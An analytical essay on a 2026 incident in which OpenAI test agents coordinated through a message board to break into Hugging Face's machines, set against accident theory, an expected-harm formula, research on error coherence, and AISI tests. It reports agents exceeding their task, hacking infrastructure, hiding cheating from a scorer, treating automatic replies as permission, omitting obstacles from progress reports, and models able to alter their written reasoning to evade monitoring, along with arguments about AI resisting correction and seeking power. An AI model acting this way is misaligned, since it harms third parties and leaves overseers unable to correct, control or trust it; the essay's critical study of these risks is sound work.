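Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined about 1,300 agent records, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the training incidents in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's report covers some of this, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not verify it.

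OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and it cut details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. To their credit, they also say that some of their judgement calls in drafting took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate, which may have made the report less critical.

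The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more trustworthy than the findings about motives. To check the data, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had the records of the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board.

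### Whether it was a system accident

The attack was an accident under the definition used here, because no person intended the harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and calls the attack "the predictable result" of its culture, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested his allegations. If they are true, OpenAI was negligent, but the attack was still an accident.

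Much of the story matches Perrow's account of a system accident. On their own, the impossible tasks would only have wasted computing time. The shared store would probably have done no harm if the agents had been able to finish their work. The exposed credentials belonged to Hugging Face users who had no part in the test. As Perrow would expect, the important connection was easy to overlook, because only a service that installed software linked the sandboxes. The alert of 27 June also had an innocent explanation, since a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. The operators at Three Mile Island dismissed the hot pipe below the relief valve for a similar reason.

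The case fits less well on coupling. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry within minutes, but OpenAI had two weeks between the first alert and the attack, and could have stopped the test on any day but did not. This supports Hopkins, who blamed Three Mile Island on poor management. Events moved too fast for an ordinary review only while the agents were inside Hugging Face, from Saturday afternoon to early Sunday morning.

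Perrow's theory also assumes that faults combine by chance, because valves and pumps do not search for ways around an obstacle. If one in 10,000 of the possible interactions in a system is dangerous, chance faults may not trigger a dangerous one for years. An agent that is stuck and tries 10,000 interactions at random has about a 63% chance of triggering one, and it can share what it finds. By searching for ways around obstacles, the agents made unlikely combinations of faults much more likely.

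The hardest fact to fit into the theory is that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main wave joined in anyway. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and a third continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. In all the records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to do so.

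The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. The agents also misunderstood something, the scorer, but they correctly identified the attack as unauthorised. The attack is probably best described as a system accident in which misalignment was one of the contributing failures.

### Weak isolation or misaligned behaviour

People who agree on these facts still disagree about which failure was fundamental. Some think it was OpenAI's failure to isolate and monitor its agents. Others think it was the training, which had produced misaligned behaviour that weak isolation merely exposed.

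OpenAI's report gives evidence for both, though it calls the attack an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, the model's persistence and the messages from other agents. OpenAI stresses that the test ran without the safeguards in its commercial products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in those products, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

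These findings support the isolation reading, but they don't excuse the company. According to Clubic, California argues in its complaint that a test without the usual safeguards needed stricter isolation than normal. The state adds that OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models its employees used but did not monitor reasoning live during training.

OODA Loop's *What Happened* supports the misalignment reading. It says models created a board for sharing ways to hack and cheat while still in training, "without the excuse" of a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI trained them on that basis. OpenAI's own report supports much of this. It says agents sometimes earned rewards in training for getting past an obstacle by breaking into part of their environment. For example, one agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no option to set it, so the agent took administrator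 control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of behaviour became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

Training had rewarded this behaviour, so it is hard to call it a freak event. The coincidence explains why the attack happened in July and why Hugging Face was the target, but not why so many agents were ready to join. Either better isolation or better training might have prevented the harm, so both readings are right about what OpenAI should have fixed.

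If poor isolation was the whole problem, such incidents should stop once a company repairs it, but if training had produced a habit, they should recur wherever a gap remains. OpenAI tightened its isolation after July, yet on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during a training run. This single case is weak evidence for the misalignment reading. The hundredfold drop is evidence against it, because it shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Even so, a hundredfold drop would leave 12 agents out of 1,200, and a single agent started the July message board.

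### Other incidents of 2026

Other incidents combined the two problems differently. Hindustan Times lists four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which evaluators had mistakenly connected models to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. This looks mostly like a failure of isolation, since the model did roughly what the test required to the wrong target. The behavior of an early version of Opus 4.6 is harder to excuse, because it read a person's private information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

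In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had also used social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The vetoed email in the Hugging Face attack therefore seems weaker evidence that models will reliably avoid social engineering.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a near miss in which an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads). If so, a safety measure caused the fault, as the zirconium plate did at the Fermi reactor.

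Nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published a month later, covers cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and has made only 27 cases public. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

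The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases, counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 in March. Those 30 days include the weeks when the Hugging Face attack was in the news, so part of the rise may come from people reporting more. Companies that look for incidents and disclose them will also appear worse than those that do neither.

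### The harm, and what the agents were good at

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories, some private datasets and many passwords and keys. One agent also altered a private copy of Hugging Face's source code and proposed the change to the company, but the change never reached the software customers use. According to the complaint, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research infrastructure, but it reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Neither report on the attack mentions any injury.

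The attack was a serious security failure that did moderate harm. By comparison, Microsoft's November outage, which does not appear to have involved an AI system, disrupted hospitals and may have cost billions of dollars. The harm at Hugging Face was limited mainly because the agents used their access to look for clues about a test. They held keys to the company's cloud accounts, internal messages and source code, and agents trying to destroy data or demand a ransom could have done far more damage with them.

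The attack supports the early-accident claim, with some reservation about how serious it was. In this one field the agents could do what skilled human attackers do, including finding unreported flaws, but their judgement was much worse. They never established how the scorer worked, although the whole project depended on it. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Several confidently predicted when their sandboxes would restart, and were wrong. The agents had every skill this attack required, although months later even the best model failed most of the professional tasks in *GDPx*.

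The case also shows a limit to Williams and Yampolskiy's rule that an AI system can do only as much harm as the power people give it allows. Replit's agent disobeyed Jason Lemkin when it deleted his database, but it already had write access to the data. Hugging Face had given OpenAI's agents no access to its internal systems, and they got it by hacking. Restricting the access people give an agent is therefore a weaker protection when the agent is good at gaining access on its own.

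## How errors and stakes change as AI systems improve

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face because they were good at hacking. But in most work, skill prevents accidents. A better driver crashes less often, and so should a better self-driving car. As AI systems improve, the harm from accidents could grow or shrink, depending partly on which effect is larger.

### Bostrom's story of safer vehicles

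*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), tells a story in which AI systems gradually take over trains, cars and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, but a driverless truck drives into oncoming traffic and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, so engineers build systems with more common sense. Cars then have fewer accidents and military robots cause less collateral damage. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and good statistics support them. Later, researchers test a much more general system in a sandbox. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they release it, and it destroys humanity.

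Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this reversal a pivot point. The danger he has in mind is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and misbehaves once it is strong enough that people can't stop it.

The statistics in the story are correct, but they don't show that greater ability would make the general system safer. Greater ability prevents the car crashes because they were caused by misjudging the road. The general system does harm because it pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and it will achieve that goal more effectively as its ability grows. Similarly, a firm may find that its best-qualified accountants make the fewest arithmetical mistakes, but that isn't evidence about whether they embezzle, and a well-qualified embezzler is harder to catch.

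The story shows that a disaster can follow a long record of improving safety, but not that it is likely to. Bostrom assumes that the system has an unintended goal, keeps it as it improves and passes every test. Unintended behavior has been easier to detect in real systems so far. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of their training environment, and left records of it, when they were still far too weak to resist being switched off.

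The story also leaves out how much work people hand over to AI systems. It covers the drop in accidents as cars get smarter, but not how many cars are on the road or what they carry.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula puts these things together. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

expected harm = decisions delegated × failure probability × harm per failure × (1 − correction rate)

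The correction rate is the share of failures that people notice and undo before they cause serious harm. The numbers in this table are invented.

| System | Decisions | Failure probability | Harm per failure | Correction rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1% | $1,000 | 90% | $1,000 |
| Later | 100,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | 90% | $100,000 |
| Later, with no correction | 100,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | 0% | $1,000,000 |

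In a hypothetical example, an early AI system fails ten times. People catch nine of the failures, and the tenth costs $1,000. A later system is ten times as reliable, but it makes a hundred times as many decisions, and each missed failure costs ten times as much. It fails 100 times, and people again catch 90% of the failures. The ten they miss cost $100,000 in total. Harm can therefore rise a hundredfold even when reliability improves tenfold. This doesn't require malice, because people naturally give a better system more to do.

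The harm from AI rises a hundredfold, but the harm per decision stays at one dollar because the gain in reliability exactly cancels the higher stakes. Whether the world becomes more dangerous depends on what the AI replaced. Suppose that people used to make the other 99,000 decisions themselves, and that their mistakes cost three dollars per decision. Handing those decisions to the AI then reduces the total harm by $198,000.

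The last row differs from the others because nobody gains from it. Harm is proportional to the share of failures that people miss, so it grows most when an organisation that catches nearly all its mistakes stops catching them. Losing a 90% correction rate multiplies harm by ten, and losing a 99% rate multiplies it by a hundred. Even a slip from 99% to 98% doubles it.

Risk can rise suddenly even when progress is gradual. Models usually improve in steps, and companies usually hand over work bit by bit, but a single cause may leave people unable to correct any failure. For example, a new model might be able to evade the tool used to monitor it. Risk could also jump if a company connected a system to something very dangerous, which could take just an afternoon.

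Averages can also make the formula misleading. Suppose a system fails ten times, and nine of the failures cost $100 each while the tenth costs $9,100, for an average of $1,000. A reviewer who catches only the expensive failure has a correction rate of 10% but prevents 91% of the harm. The formula is also too simple because it treats its four factors as separate, when a change in one can change another. For example, people may supervise a more reliable machine less effectively.

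### Reliable machines and unpractised supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can take away the easy parts of an operator's job and make the hard parts harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, where a computer controls the process and a person is supposed to take over when something goes wrong.

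An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that automation has left unused. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct. Physical skills and knowledge both fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own attempt to fix it. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

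The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have time for this, and so has very little information to act on.

Watching a reliable machine is no easier than taking over from it. According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. And if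 engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

Suppose that a machine's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and that its supervisors, who now rarely see a failure, catch 50% of them instead of 90%. The machine fails one-tenth as often, but the share of decisions that end in an uncorrected failure only halves, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the supervisors stopped catching failures altogether, the share would return to 1 in 1,000. If they had originally caught 99% of failures, that would be ten times their starting rate of 1 in 10,000.

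Bainbridge argues for what to expect and cites some supporting research, but she does not measure how fast correction declines. Her argument has lasted well. Barry Strauch's retrospective, also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits her with predicting concerns about automation that later led to incidents and accidents, and its subtitle calls the ironies "still unresolved".

The comparison with AI is imperfect because an engineer who reviews an AI agent's code does not have to take the controls within seconds, and can run tests or ask a colleague. Other software can also do the monitoring, as Bainbridge recommended. When an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September 2026, most of the delay in stopping the training run came after software had noticed the problem. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alert after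 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

Bainbridge also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that people can follow. Language models offer something similar when they write out their reasoning before they act, because people and monitoring software can read it. But this reasoning is becoming less dependable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes tests of whether OpenAI's models could alter their written reasoning when told to. With reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI considers a high rate undesirable because a model that can control what it writes may be harder to monitor.

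AI systems' ordinary progress reports can be unreliable too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's safety documents, quotes the company's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A reviewer who relies on such a report will not correct the problems it omits.

### Errors that recur and errors that vary

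The vehicles in Bostrom's story make mistakes, while the general system pursues the wrong goal. The study of industrial accidents is a good guide to the failures of advanced AI if those failures are mostly erratic mistakes, but Bostrom's story is a better guide if they mostly come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, pointed out that people who fear misaligned AI usually assume a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it did would serve one goal. Humans are apparently the cleverest animals on the planet, yet he described us as a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. An early reply, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, found his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

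In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to settle the question by measurement. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose you put a 100-gram weight on a kitchen scale several times. A scale that always reads 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A scale that reads 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance. A scale that reads 100 half the time and 120 the other half has an average reading of 110, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 100 and its average squared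 error is 200.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next instead of recurring. Over a set of questions, it is

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The three scales have error-incoherence scores of 0, 1 and 0.5. The score describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many, so a model can become much more accurate while its error-incoherence rises.

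Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known target, because bias only has a meaning relative to a right answer. They used several kinds:

| Task | What the model did | How they measured error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | Probability given to each answer, compared with the correct one |
| SWE-bench | Fixed real software problems by using tools | Which automatic tests the new code passed |
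| Safety questions | Answered questions about matters such as self-preservation and changes to its goals | Chosen answers, or the variation between free-form answers |
| Artificial task | Imitated a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function | Distance from the lowest point |

For the multiple-choice tasks, Hägele and colleagues used a version of bias and variance suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them are far behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. They did not retrain the models, so the variance comes from randomness in a finished model's output and, in the multiple-choice tests, from changes in the examples shown to it first.

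### Reasoning length and model size

The clearest finding was that, in every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer and produce more guessing, so to check whether difficulty explained this, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

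Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning improved accuracy and, for most of them, slightly reduced error-incoherence. The researchers think a larger allowance may help a model go back and correct itself. But this reduction was much smaller than the increase seen when a model happened to reason for unusually long on a particular question.

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model took to answer them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

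A larger model's errors can be more incoherent even if the model is less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 10 on hard questions, 6 from squared bias and 4 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 5, 2 from squared bias and 3 from variance. The larger model varies less, but its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 0.6 rather than 0.4 because bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues saw bias fall faster than variance as models grew in the artificial task, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming at it over many steps.

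The paper also reports Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which one group ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about how people use the two words, and I'd give it little weight as evidence about future machines.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Erratic errors are easier to catch because one can run the task again and see whether the answers agree. Repetition does not help with an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, because the first attempt has already done the damage. It also does not help with errors that recur, because the average contains the same error.

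### From test answers to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The paper's accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

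They give two reasons to expect this. First, a language model produces a long series of steps, and very few of the possible systems that do so also steer reliably towards a fixed goal, so developers would have to work hard to build one that does. Second, small deviations tend to accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, responds to the first reason by pointing out that very few possible systems write grammatical English, yet language models do. Developers are trying hard to build systems that can pursue difficult tasks for a long time, so the rarity of such systems is not much comfort. The post accepts that the experiments support a finding about task length, but it argues that in most of them larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example,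 error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

The post's more important objection is to the measure itself. A model that hardly ever makes an error still scores very high on error-incoherence if its variance is tiny and its bias is a thousand times smaller. The critic asks why a high score should reassure anyone about the model's goals. The critic also says that the small models in the artificial task missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to aim at something else.

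In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded that their use of "coherence" had confused readers, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also admitted that parts of their blog post were sloppy, and revised it. But they defended the paper, saying that a model with rare and inconsistent errors would be preferable because its bad behaviour would be less likely to combine into a larger effect. They also said that scheming would show up as bias, since a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

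This last reply seems wrong for a model that schemes only occasionally. Suppose that a model does something harmful in a share *q* of its attempts at a task. If one scores harm as 1 and no harm as 0, the average is *q*, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). The total error is *q*, so

error-incoherence = *q*(1 − *q*) / *q* = 1 − *q*

A model that does the harmful thing once in 100 attempts scores 0.99, whether the harm was a random slip or the model had a settled aim and acted on it only when it saw a good opportunity. For outcomes of this kind, the score depends only on how often the harm happens, so it can't be used to tell whether there was a goal behind it.

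Variation in method can also be misleading, because a system can try many methods in pursuit of the same goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried many routes and disagreed about tactics, but most of them were after something that would help them score well. A test with a single right answer also reveals little about whether a model has a different goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

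However, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which, they believe, training had not rewarded the wrong thing. If it had, they would expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model gets closer to what training rewarded and makes fewer random errors. The Hugging Face attack fits this rather well. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking through obstacles, and most of the agents on the message board joined in, so the error was recurring rather than random.

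The finding about length is good evidence that long jobs make these models' errors less predictable, and it gives some support to the accident theorists' view of AI. The evidence for the paper's conclusion about goals is much weaker. Its advice to give more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals is better supported than its prediction.

### Two OpenAI models compared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Each model had a security task with a limited scope, and the evaluators recorded whether it attacked software outside that scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 completed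 none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that this result came from a smaller set of tests.

The attacks were sustained. In some runs Astra created false identities and used them to deceive simulated software developers, which requires many consistent steps. Astra was erratic from one run to the next, since most runs did not end in a completed attack, but it was often quite coherent within a run. By the formula above, Astra's error-incoherence would be about 0.71 and Sol's 0.94, so Astra would count as more coherent simply because it attacked more often.

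Several features of the test make the rates a poor estimate of what would happen in ordinary use. AISI switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity. All the targets were simulated, and the models may have behaved differently if they realised this. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In some of those cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When the evaluators stated that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks became much rarer but did not stop, so unclear instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

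The rates also reflect both willingness and skill, because a model has to attempt an attack and succeed at it. If both models had attempted attacks in 40% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, they would have completed attacks at about the observed rates. AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The distinction matters little to the target of an attack, because a model that gets better at completing attacks is more dangerous even if it is no more inclined to attempt them.

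In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has an interest in a favourable result, though its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

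Both sets of results can be right. Astra may be safer than Sol at routine programming and more dangerous when it has a hacking task and no filters. If so, there is no single level of capability beyond which smarter systems stop being safer. The same improvement can reduce harm in one setting and increase it in another, so the overall effect depends on how much of each kind of work people give the system.

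One reason for the difference may be persistence. OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and describing its actions accurately. Mint reports that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between greater persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. An agent that gives up easily fails at more of its tasks but is less likely to break into something to finish one. The formula's single failure probability therefore combines at least two, the chance of not finishing a task and the chance of taking an unauthorised action, and a developer can reduce one while increasing the other.

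Harm per failure also seems to be rising. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a model that can take over a whole network can do much more damage when it goes wrong than one that can't. Even if Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol in ordinary work, expected harm rises if the amount of work multiplied by the harm per failure more than doubles.

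## Systems that can foresee and resist correction

Most of the accidents described so far did limited harm because someone noticed the problem and stopped it. Someone at Three Mile Island closed the backup valve, Jason Lemkin restored his database, and Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents, even though they had tried to conceal their cheating, mainly from an automated scorer. The main argument for a sharp rise in risk near human-level intelligence is that more capable systems might resist correction, and might be good at it.

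Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Accidents stay limited because people notice most failures and undo them.
2. A system that can predict its overseers as well as they can predict it can make its failures hard to notice or undo.
3. Some systems with this ability will have aims that conflict with correction.
4. One of them could gain enough power to prevent correction altogether.

Harm that people could once have repaired would then be permanent. In the formula for expected harm, the correction rate would fall to zero.

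Human level matters here because the overseers are human. But overseers have advantages over an AI system that a manager doesn't have over a cashier. They can run the system thousands of times in slightly different situations, read its written reasoning and go back to an earlier version. A cashier under that much scrutiny would struggle to steal even if she were cleverer than her manager, so a system might have to be well above human level to get away with much. It would need less ability if its overseers were careless. OpenAI's staff saw their agents' activity in June and let the test continue. The second step therefore supports a threshold that depends on how well people are watching and need not be at human level.

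### What counts as loss of control

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses a broad definition, under which people have lost control of an autonomous system if they can't count on being able to steer it, limit what it does or shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

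Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends heavily on the definition. California's claim that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents in testing may be true in the panel's sense, but it is unlikely to be true in the Safety Report's, because OpenAI seems to have regained control without enormous cost. California law already lists loss of control as an incident developers should report, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear definition in common use.

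*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scale for the severity of loss of control from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A "deviation" causes harm without national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The Hugging Face attack was a deviation on this scale. The four-step argument is about strict loss of control, which has never happened, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases.

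The argument is also about systems that actively undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes this from passive loss of control, which happens without the systems undermining it. An example of the passive kind is a government that might come to depend on automated decisions that no official understands any more.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that people could lose control of a system if it has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it to. In his view, all three conditions were met in the summer of 2026. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and its web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says that the brief it summarizes gives no estimate of probability or timing. But the panel doesn't treat this uncertainty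 as evidence that systems will stay controllable.

### Why many goals could favour the same means

A system has a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a task that it cannot finish once someone has switched it off, even if it does not fear death. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of a system that proves mathematical theorems. Money would help it, because it could hire research assistants or rent more computers. The same is true of a system that designs drugs or sells shoes. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Pursuing those intermediate goals is called power-seeking.

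The thesis is about what would be useful to a system, and a system won't necessarily do what is useful to it. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks, because they have other values and expect to get caught. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether a system seeks power depends on the system and its constraints.

A system's values come from its training, which can go wrong without anyone noticing. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It picked up shields, which helped against the monsters, and then kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. During training, valuing shields and valuing safety had led to the same behaviour, so both earned the same rewards. Similarly, a system that has only worked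 under supervision may have learned to stay within its limits always, or only when someone would notice.

Bales and colleagues summarise several objections to the convergence thesis. Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure that the improved version would keep its goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that any intelligence general enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals, and would not keep a monstrous one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened whole populations without giving up such goals.

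The best criticism seems to come from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. He points out that safety depends on the goals future systems develop, which human intentions and training will constrain. We may therefore learn little about real goals from a proof about most *possible* ones. This makes evidence about training more important than the general thesis. That is why it is worrying that training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into their environment, as OpenAI has admitted.

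#### Doubts about stable aims

AI systems may not have lasting aims at all. Eric Drexler has argued that people can build very advanced AI without giving it such aims, and that they should. Joe Carlsmith thinks developers will build goal-directed systems on purpose because they are so useful, or training will produce them by accident. Companies now sell agents that persist with a task for hours, which so far supports Carlsmith's view.

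Persistence on one job is different from an aim that survives from one job to the next. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept at it for days, but they were trying to get a good score on a particular test. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors vary more as a task gets longer, which is some evidence against a steady hidden purpose, though their error-incoherence score cannot rule one out.

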